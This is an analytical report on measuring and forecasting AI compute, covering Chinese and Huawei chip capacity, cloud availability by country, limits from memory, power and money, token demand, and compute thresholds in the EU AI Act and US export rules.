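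TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. They would be equivalent to about 81,000 H100s in arithmetic performance, or 191,000 in memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth is the more relevant measure here because DeepSeek intends to use the chips to serve users and has no current plan to train on them. The installation may take a while, since DeepSeek would need half of the roughly 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026.

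Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend 910Cs so that all can exchange data at full speed, while Nvidia's equivalent, a rack of GB200s, connects 72 chips. The Huawei system provides about 295 H100e and the Nvidia rack 182, so Huawei uses more than five times as many chips to get 1.6 times the computing power. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) cites estimates that Huawei's approach uses two to four times as much energy for the same output.

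A larger Huawei system, due in late 2026, links 8,192 Ascend 950s. On paper it has over 4,000 H100e, but its chips can no longer all communicate at full speed at once. Messages between distant chips share links, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published network measurements that would show how much this slows the system.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power in August 2026, using satellite images to see which buildings have cooling equipment and whether the fans are turning. That is about 476 H100e per megawatt, compared with 688 for H100s and 1,211 for GB200s. An analyst who calculated the site's compute from its power and assumed it used GB200s would get 206,000 H100e, about two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about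 fourteen times as much compute as the Inner Mongolia site.

These figures are all based on peak speeds, and there are few good measurements of how Huawei's chips perform in practice. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. This difference could matter as much as the hardware, since Epoch AI cites a test in which two programs for running models on the same type of Nvidia rack produced 1,920 and 9,228 tokens per second per chip.

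The software gap may not last. Bruegel notes that Huawei has open-sourced CANN and offers a plug-in that lets PyTorch code run on Ascend chips. Chinese laboratories that can't get enough Nvidia chips have good reason to find and fix the remaining faults. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim alongside DeepSeek's own account of Huawei's systems. One failed run on an earlier generation of chips is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese developers can train now.

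### Memory and Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s (880,000 H100e). Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e, so Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's intervals most favorable to Huawei, the share is only 6%. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's 2026 chips are equivalent to about 1.15 million H100s, between 5 and 6% of Nvidia's total.

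The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production. The estimate of 1.5 million chips includes 750,000 950PRs, which don't use it, and 430,000 910Cs that use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Only 240,000 chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei could make only those, Nvidia's output in 2026 would be nearly 200 times Huawei's. Epoch AI separates this ratio into two factors: Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic from each gigabyte.

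The first factor should shrink to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory factories expand, while the second should grow to 9 because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. The gap would still be about a hundredfold, but more memory would no longer help Huawei nearly as much as better chips.

Imports could change China's total compute much faster than Huawei's production could. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a scenario in which the United States exports three million H200s to China in 2026. Each H200 counts as one H100e, so these imports alone would exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China could use at the time of its count.

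### Many owners, many kinds of chip

ChinaTalk's figures imply that China has about 4.8 million accelerators, averaging less than 0.4 H100e each. They come from more than a dozen designers, and software written for one designer's chips often needs changes to run on another's. The accelerators also belong to many companies, local governments and state bodies. Parrack raises the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. If China could have put all 1.82 million H100e into one project, that project would have had slightly more compute than OpenAI did at the end of 2025.

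The government is far from being able to do this. In December 2025, its national platform could monitor 857,000 PFLOPS but could assign work to only 96,000, according to the Xinhua article *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个，规模超890PB* (高, 2025). Those 96,000 PFLOPS are equivalent to 97,000 H100e, or about 6% of the official total. By March 2026 the platform had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS, but connecting a cluster doesn't mean its owner will give it up. Owners are presumably using most of the rest, so pooling it would interrupt services that people use.

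### Counting places instead of chips

No chip count exists for most other countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, records where people can rent AI chips from public clouds. Its original method, set out in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, counts "cloud regions", the areas in which a cloud company groups its data centres. Researchers check the companies' websites for the kinds of chip each region offers, then add up the regions by country.

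The OECD paper *The geography of AI compute* describes a 2023 pilot that found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD members hosted chips suitable for training advanced models, and four more had chips suitable only for running them. The other 21 had no public cloud compute for AI. A university or small business in those countries can rent chips abroad, but chips at home respond faster and fall under domestic law.

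The current version, described by the OECD, queries cloud companies' systems automatically and counts smaller units called availability zones. Each zone gets the rank of its best chip. A zone with one A100 ranks the same as one with 100,000 B300s, although each B300 does about seven times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an A100. The OECD also reports the share of a country's zones at each rank, so a country with one zone and one good chip scores 100% at that chip's rank.

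The method leaves out private and government clusters and does not yet cover Huawei, Oracle or CoreWeave, so neither Colossus nor Horinger would affect its results. An Oracle cluster in Johor would not either, even if it held more chips than all the zones the OECD counts in Malaysia. The data can show that a country has no training chips for rent from the companies covered, but they can't rank the countries that do.

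Some datasets list individual clusters and measure their size. In one of these, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, while Germany, France and Japan had marginal shares, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat its Chinese figures as a lower bound. The newer trade data put China's share at 10%, but this does not show that its share has fallen, because the two figures come from different methods.

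Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 2 GW of AI data centre capacity by the end of 2026, mostly in the Nordic countries. The projection uses a database of known and announced AI data centres of at least 10 MW. If the 2 GW is IT power and the chips resemble OpenAI's at the end of 2025, Europe will have about 1.9 million H100e. If it is facility power with a PUE of 1.3, the figure is about 1.5 million. In either case, Europe will have roughly as much compute as OpenAI alone had a year earlier.

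The forecast for 2031 is almost 21 GW, with 37% in France. This requires growth of 60% a year and assumes that developers will build most of what they have announced. The forecast also describes countries as compute "owners", although a list of sites shows only where the chips are. An American company could own a cluster in Norway and use it to serve customers in Texas. If compute were counted by where chips are made, Europe's total would be close to zero. Bruegel notes that Europe has no globally significant AI chip designer, even though the world's chipmakers depend on its lithography machines.

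### Far less compute, only months behind

Wang puts the lead of American laboratories over Chinese ones at six to nine months, and Brookings puts it at several months or more. One might expect a lead of years if the United States has seven times as much compute as China.

The two gaps are easier to reconcile than they look, because the inputs to leading models grow so fast. Suppose that Chinese developers have the same methods as American ones and always have a seventh of the compute. Their effective compute today then equals what the Americans had at an earlier date. If the leaders' effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, the lag in years is:

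lag = ln 7 ÷ ln G

Compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms add a 2.8-fold yearly gain, so effective compute grows 14-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a sevenfold shortage of compute would lag by about nine months. If algorithms add a tenfold gain, as Epoch AI guesses, effective compute grows 50-fold a year and the lag is six months. A sevenfold shortage could therefore produce the lag that Wang describes.

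This match deserves the same suspicion as ChinaTalk's, because individual laboratories train the models, and the compute gap between laboratories may be much wider than the gap between countries. ChinaTalk's demand estimate puts China's total training compute at 128,000 H100e, while OpenAI alone had about 870,000 H100e for research at the end of 2025. If the leading Chinese laboratory has a twentieth of its rival's compute, the formula gives a lag of nine to fourteen months. The actual lag is shorter, so something other than compute would then have to explain the difference.

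One possible explanation is distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the lag has stayed at a few months because Chinese developers distill each new American model and release their own a few months later. A steady lag is poor evidence for this, because a constant ratio of compute and a constant growth rate would produce one even without copying. Distillation probably helps, but how much is unknown. Anthropic also wants the US government to disrupt distillation and to restrict Chinese laboratories' access to compute, though as their competitor it would gain from both.

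Like other followers, Chinese developers can learn from published work and so need fewer experiments. They can reserve their best chips, including smuggled Blackwells and those rented abroad, for training, and use H20s and Ascends to serve users. A country can therefore be short of chips overall and still have enough for a few strong models.

The shortage should be more visible in how much those models are used. Serving ten times as many customers takes roughly ten times as many chips, and companies can't avoid that by learning from published research. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices and weaker demand for business software in China probably explain part of that difference, so revenue is only a rough guide to the compute gap.

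Parrack argues that the lead in compute matters more than the few-month lead in models, and will matter more as AI improves, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments and serve more users. If so, a model gap that has been steady for two years could widen even if the ratio of chips stays the same. That depends on whether extra AI researchers speed up research, and the evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind is still mixed.

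## Forecasting under several limits

Keeping a lead in compute requires adding chips, and a shortage of memory, electricity or money may prevent that. A forecast that extends a single trend, such as chip sales, will be too high once any of these runs short. It is safer to project each input separately, convert every projection to H100e and use the smallest as the forecast.

### Taking the smallest projection

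Suppose a laboratory wants to forecast its fleet at the end of 2027 and will use only GB200s. The supplies and intervals in the table are hypothetical, but the conversion rates are based on real hardware and OpenAI's implied rental price in 2025.

| Limit | Median supply | Conversion | Median, H100e | 90% interval | How often it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged processors | 593,000 chips | 2.53 H100e each | 1.5 million | 1.1–2.0 million | 9% |
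| High-bandwidth memory | 88,000 terabytes | 13.6 H100e per terabyte | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.8 million | 42% |
| IT power | 1,075 MW | 1,211 H100e per MW | 1.3 million | 0.8–2.1 million | 30% |
| Money | $22.4 billion a year | $1.60 per H100e-hour | 1.6 million | 0.8–3.2 million | 19% |

A program draws a random value for each limit, with independent lognormal errors, then keeps the smallest and records which limit it came from. Over many thousands of draws, the median fleet is about 1.02 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.69 to 1.38 million.

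That median is 15% below the median for memory, the lowest of the four, because in nearly every draw at least one supply turns out worse than expected. Memory binds most often, but unlimited memory would raise the median only to about 1.14 million, since power or money would usually bind at a slightly higher level. Money has the highest median but still binds in about a fifth of the draws because it is the most uncertain.

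The errors may not be independent, because an AI boom could bring the laboratory more money and also lead its suppliers to expand. If all four errors always moved together, the median would be 1.2 million.

The program calculates usable compute by multiplying each simulated fleet by the share available for research and by utilisation. It should not also deduct chips that don't yet have electricity, because the power limit already excludes them.

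A forecast also needs separate production dates for each component. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the processors about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package them with memory about 8 weeks before. Chips shipped in 2025 therefore used processors made from about September 2024 onward. In Epoch AI's simulation, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production.

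Hardly anyone else needs high-bandwidth memory, so AI chips would use most of it even in a glut, and a 90% share does not prove a shortage. Better evidence is that all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and that customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then became the main limit and will probably remain so through 2027. Advanced processors were easier to get because AI companies could outbid phone makers for them.

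Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) estimated the largest training run possible in 2030 under each of several limits.

| Limit | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at sites across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (steps that must happen in order) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

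"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible and that power would probably be the first limit reached. But the ranges for power, chips and data overlap so much that any of the three could be reached first.

### When the leading laboratories run out of room

World production can limit a laboratory that has plenty of money and power. In an example from May 2026, Epoch AI supposes that two laboratories hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world's total triples. After t years their share is:

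share = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles in 2.4 years and reaches 84% after five. It would reach 100% after 5.6 years, and from then on the two laboratories could only triple their compute each year, like everyone else. In practice they would slow down earlier, because other companies hold much of the capacity under long contracts and other leading developers want more of it.

The date depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at that rate and the laboratories kept quadrupling theirs each year, they would double their share in a year and a half and be unable to increase it further after 3.4 years.

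To keep quadrupling after that, they would need the whole industry to quadruple with them. In 2025, additions to world compute grew 2.7-fold while the large cloud companies' capital spending grew 70%, so each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much compute as the year before. At that rate of improvement, AI spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $6 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

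Mistaking growth in power for growth in computing would greatly change this forecast. OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its power will have grown from 1.9 GW at a rate of 2.5-fold a year. Other forecasts for 2026 imply that power at OpenAI and Anthropic will grow 2.5- to 3-fold. Someone who took those rates for growth in computing, and compared them with a world total that triples each year, would conclude that the laboratories' share will stay at 20% at the higher rate or fall to 8% within five years at the lower rate.

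Epoch AI accounts for better chips and expects the two laboratories' computing capacity to grow about fourfold in 2026. That is reasonable but a little high. OpenAI's H100e per megawatt rose by about a third a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, if power grows 2.5 to 3 times a year, computing capacity grows 3.3 to 4 times. With growth of 3.3 times a year, the two laboratories would have 34% of world compute after five years, compared with 84% at fourfold growth.

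### Will demand for tokens exceed supply?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the number of tokens that the newest chips could produce with the number that people may want. It estimates supply by assuming that all 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 run Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters, and that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second.

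The calculation uses the roofline rule, which says that a batch of requests takes as long as its arithmetic or its memory traffic, whichever is slower. The rule applies to the whole batch because the chips can use their spare arithmetic to read the next prompts while memory limits the writing of answers. Many providers also have a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check them in one pass, which raises output by a further factor of 1.6 to 2. Epoch AI fitted the formulas to 111 benchmark runs. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

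The demand estimate starts from about 30 million software engineers, 47% of whom use AI daily. It assumes that each daily user wants between 1 million and 25 million output tokens a day. The low figure is roughly the average for Meta's employees, and the high figure is what the $300 daily budget reportedly given to some Apple engineers would buy from Kimi. Total demand would then be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

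Demand seems to grow about tenfold a year, judging by how many tokens Google and the industry as a whole process, while supply grows 3.4-fold. The gap therefore shrinks by a factor of 2.9 each year. The table shows how long it would take demand to pass supply at those rates, for 1,000-token answers.

| Prompt length | Supply, output tokens per second | Starting from high demand | Starting from low demand |
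|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 1.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 0.4 years | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | already short | 0.8 years |

Epoch AI concludes that a crunch is probably near. The table supports this for agents working with very long prompts, but for short prompts the crunch could be four years away.

The demand figures describe what engineers might want, and Apple's $300 is a ceiling rather than typical use. Actual traffic was much lower, at about 5 billion tokens a second across all providers worldwide, including prompts. If one token in nine was output, as in the 8,000-token case, that is about 560 million output tokens a second, or 3% of the supply for prompts of that length. However, the supply figure leaves none of these chips for training or research, and many leading models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6.

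The evidence since May is mixed. The study predicted that tokens from large models would become more expensive, but Phillips had reported by late November that token prices had plunged. Average prices can fall because customers move to smaller models, so this is only weak evidence against a crunch. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the study assumed. Growth at that rate would lengthen the waits in the table by about 40%.

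### When customers take the new chips

Research compute can stagnate while a laboratory's total grows quickly. Suppose a laboratory has 1 million H100e and uses half for research and half to serve customers. If its total triples in a year and customer demand grows fivefold, customers take 2.5 million and research still has 500,000. If both rates continued for another year, customers would need 12.5 million H100e, but the laboratory would have only 9 million. It would have to raise prices or ration use, as Anthropic did when it reduced quotas at peak hours.

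More efficient inference could prevent most of this. If demand for tokens grows tenfold but each chip-hour produces three times as many tokens, customers need only 3.3 times as many chips. Research compute then grows 2.7-fold in the first year, not much less than total compute.

A laboratory's own agents can also reduce the compute available for experiments. If 1,000 researchers each started with agents that used 16 H100e, and that use doubled every month as it recently did at OpenAI, the total would reach about 1 million H100e in six months. That growth has to slow soon, or the agents will leave no chips for the experiments they design.

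Forecasters disagree about how laboratories will divide their compute. In *Compute Forecast*, written for the scenario AI 2027, Dean (2025) expects the leading company to use only about 20% of its compute for customers by the end of 2027. It would use 35% for experiments, about 20% for generating synthetic data and about 20% for training models. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, so the forecast implies a large shift towards research.

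### From compute to AI progress

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate what slower growth in compute would do to METR's "time horizon". This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI agent completes half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model treats training compute and experiment compute separately:

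growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + k × growth of experiment compute)

All growth rates are logarithmic. γ is the effect of effective compute on the horizon, and k is the effect of experiment compute on algorithmic progress.

If both kinds of compute grow together, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to theirs. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, its logarithmic rate would halve, and the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from five-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, about a working month, takes five doublings. That would take 35 months at the old rate and 70 at the new one.

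OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Under those projections, the model forecasts that AI will complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the progress happens after the slowdown.

The formula can also estimate the effect of limited experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, and in their data OpenAI's compute grew about 3.3-fold a year, nearly the same rate as the horizon. That makes k roughly 1. If experiment compute stopped growing while training compute continued on trend, the horizon would grow at about half its old rate, a slowdown that a forecast based on total compute would miss.

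The model assumes that compute, not staff or AI agents, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out rapid self-improvement through software alone, but the evidence on whether labour can replace compute is too mixed to justify ruling it out. The experimental support is also limited. Across different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, horizons increased roughly steadily with training compute, but the trend flattened somewhat for the largest models.

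Recent progress also fits poorly with a fixed ratio between growth in time horizons and growth in compute. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Compute growth did not speed up nearly as much. The post forecasts that growth in time horizons will slow again once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

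*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) also uses compute to adjust the dates for a "takeoff", the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence. Progress at 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace would put takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Accounting for expected slowdowns in training compute and human labour moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The group's later model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), simulates the leading AI model's training run. In the simulation, better algorithms help only after a company has trained a model with them, so takeoff is somewhat slower. Users can also test the effect of cutting the available compute. One of the forecasters notes that the input data had not changed since December 2025, and now expects more AI investment than they did then.

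### Earlier forecasts against the record

Later estimates are now available to compare with Dean's April 2025 forecast. The 2024 stock in the last column follows from Epoch AI's finding that the stock tripled in 2025, and the 2026 figure assumes growth of 2.5 to 3 times.

| | Dean's figure | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.7 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million |
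| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | 50–60 million |
| AI data centre power, end of 2025 | 15 GW | about 30 GW |

The forecast for 2025 was only 10% too low, partly by luck. Dean overestimated the initial stock and underestimated its growth, and the two errors nearly cancelled. They no longer cancel by the end of 2026. Dean assumed growth of 2.25-fold a year, which was close to Epoch AI's long-run trend of 2.3-fold for Nvidia's chips since 2019, but Epoch AI found that capacity from all designers had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Dean correctly named packaging and memory as the limits on production but underestimated how quickly their suppliers would expand.

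The power forecast was wrong by a factor of two because the chips needed more electricity than Dean assumed. At the 945 H100e per megawatt estimated for OpenAI, 20 million H100e need 21 GW of IT power, or about 27 GW with a PUE of 1.3. That is close to Europe 2031's figure of 30 GW for the start of 2026.

Epoch AI's 2024 study was too cautious about power. Its central case had about 30 GW available for AI data centres in the United States in 2030. If the United States had roughly 70% of the world's 30 GW of AI data centre capacity at the start of 2026, it already had about 21 GW. The study relied partly on the growth plans of utilities, which underestimated how much customers would pay for electricity.

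The size of the largest training run has depended more on laboratories' choices than on how much compute they had. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from mid-2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 25 times GPT-4's estimated total from early 2023, in line with the fourfold yearly growth that the 2024 study set out to test. But OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, running for 90 days at 40% of its 16-bit peak, could have done ten times as much computation as Grok 4's run used. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's best guess was that nobody had done a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. A forecast of what is feasible should therefore not be treated as a forecast of what laboratories will train.

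Individual AI sites have grown faster than expected. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an April 2025 projection by Epoch AI that the leading AI supercomputer would need 2 million chips and 9 GW in June 2030. At that time, the performance of leading systems was doubling every nine months. Since August 2024, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Over five years, doubling every seven months instead of nine would produce a site nearly four times as large.

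Europe 2031 forecasts that growth will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because factories will not have enough lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips. It forecasts 370 GW of AI capacity worldwide by then, about 12 times the level at the start of 2026. If chips also do 28% more arithmetic per watt each year, as they did on average from 2010 to 2024, computing capacity would grow about 40-fold. Europe 2031 describes the slowdown as already visible, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant slowdown after 2024.

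### Signs that the limit is changing

| Limit | Sign that it is tightening | Recent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Leading AI chip designers use nearly all of it | Eased to 80–85% during 2025 |
| Memory | Memory takes a growing share of spending on chip components | 52% in early 2024, 63% in late 2025 |
| Advanced processors | AI chips take a growing share of production | 11–12% in 2025 |
| Power | Chips take longer to go from sale to operation | Probably one to two quarters at the end of 2025 |
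| Money | Capital spending exceeds cash from operations | Expected in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Customer demand | Research gets a smaller share of compute | OpenAI: 74% in 2024, about 50% in 2025 |

The memory shares come from Epoch AI and somewhat overstate scarcity, because newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. The money row refers to Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, their combined spending was on course to overtake their cash flow. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same rate.

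Chip rents help show whether supply or demand has changed. If memory makers are sold out and rents are rising, chips are probably the limit. If rents fall while servers stand unsold, the limit is more likely to be customers' money or their demand for AI. Long leases became cheaper in November 2026, although the memory shortage was supposed to last through 2027. Falling rents and a memory shortage can coexist for a while because companies order chips many months before renting them out, so memory will still look scarce for some time after demand weakens.

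## Compute measures in law and policy

Governments have begun to write compute thresholds into law. This gives companies a reason to avoid crossing them, so a measure that is good enough for forecasting can still work poorly as a legal rule.

### The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and places extra duties on developers of those that may pose "systemic risk". These extra duties are meant for models about as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act has no direct measure of such capability, so it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total is this capable. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

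Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, and explain how they estimated the compute (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). They can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before those powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

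The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines with an annex on training compute. Developers must count all computing that directly contributes to changing a model's parameters, including the main training run, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

Reflection's Beam model is a good test of that rule. Its main run took 3.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the 10²⁵ threshold. The reinforcement learning that followed used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, which could have done 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at their 16-bit peak. Beam would reach the threshold if those chips averaged 12% of peak. But about 80% of them were generating attempts for the model to learn from. If that compute doesn't count, the other chips would have needed to average nearly 60% of peak, which is very unlikely. It probably should count, since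 compute used to generate synthetic data does. Even then, Beam could be above or below the threshold, because utilisation is often low in reinforcement learning.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in how to count compute create loopholes. They propose seven accounting principles, partly so that the rules don't discourage developers from reducing risks. If safety training counts toward a compute threshold, for example, a developer just below the threshold has a reason to do less of it.

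### Three objections to training thresholds

The European Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter argue in a joint article that the proxy is getting worse. DeepMind has an interest in this argument because the EU rule applies to its models, but the evidence is public.

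Some operations improve a model far more than others. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and o1's additional training probably took less than 10% of the compute originally used to train GPT-4o. A developer could therefore train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, use another 10% to train it to reason, and get a much stronger model that is still below the threshold. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, and o1 also uses more compute to answer each question.

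Laboratories also use compute that the usual sum of pre-training and post-training leaves out. When a smaller model is distilled from a larger one, the sum normally omits the larger model's training. It also omits reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. It can also leave out the generation of synthetic data, which took about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU counts synthetic data, but President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not.

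The remaining objection is that a model can do more after training if it is given coding tools, web search, or more computing time for each answer. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes the same Claude model much better at programming without further training. Counting training operations more carefully would not capture any of these gains.

Epoch AI still sees a role for thresholds as a first filter. A developer sets a rough compute budget before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figure is comparable across companies. The most capable models will probably still be among those trained with the most compute. A regulator can use compute to choose which models to examine, then rely on tests to judge them. A threshold will miss some capable models trained with little compute, though the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic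 risk.

### Setting and verifying the threshold

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends using compute only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The threshold would have to rise to keep doing this. The Act's 10²⁵ FLOP was about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute, and half of Grok 4's would have been 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2025. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of capability would have to fall, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach that level. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP when the Act entered into force in August 2024 needs only about 9 × 10²³ now. The Act provides for updates to the threshold, but the Commission has to decide which of these aims an update should serve.

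The study suggests that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training, before the run begins. An auditor can check a declared compute total by calculating it either from the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran, or from the model's parameters and training tokens. Reflection's figures for speed and lost time on Beam imply about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within 10% of the total calculated from parameters and tokens.

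That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers usually calculate utilisation from parameters and tokens. A developer who reported half the true number of tokens would also report half the true utilisation, and the two totals would still match. An auditor needs a separate measurement of utilisation, such as one from the chip counters that Pedersen and colleagues used.

Undeclared runs are harder to find. Running at 40% of peak performance, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have done 10²⁵ FLOP in about four hours, so a run of that size could easily go unnoticed among a month's experiments. Erben and colleagues discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. A cloud company can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model.

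### Export limits and the H200 rule

US export controls aim to limit how much advanced AI China can train and run. That amount depends on the combined capacity of all of China's chips, but the rules mainly classify each chip individually by total processing performance (TPP), which combines its peak speed with the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H20 met the limits in force when it was designed, although it generates text for a single user faster than an H100 does.

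The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the export licensing policy for advanced chips in January 2026 and added a memory limit. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, had reviewed applications to export these chips to China with a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case if the chip is below both limits in the table.

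| | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 7,700 |

The memory limit prevents Nvidia from combining a slower processor with the B200's memory to make a new chip that excels at inference. It does not restrict the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China.

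The rule separately caps shipments of a product to China at half the number shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely. The US government also takes a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the cap could allow between 787,000 and 1 million H200s. A million would add more than 50% to the 1.82 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimated were already in China.

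Exporters must also certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. IFP finds only weak evidence that selling existing H200 stock would do so. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock in late 2025, and quarterly sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from a peak of 791,000 to 23,000. Making new ones is different, because the H200 and B200 use the same memory stacks, six for an H200 and eight for a B200. If memory makers can't produce any more, then:

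100,000 H200s × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s delayed

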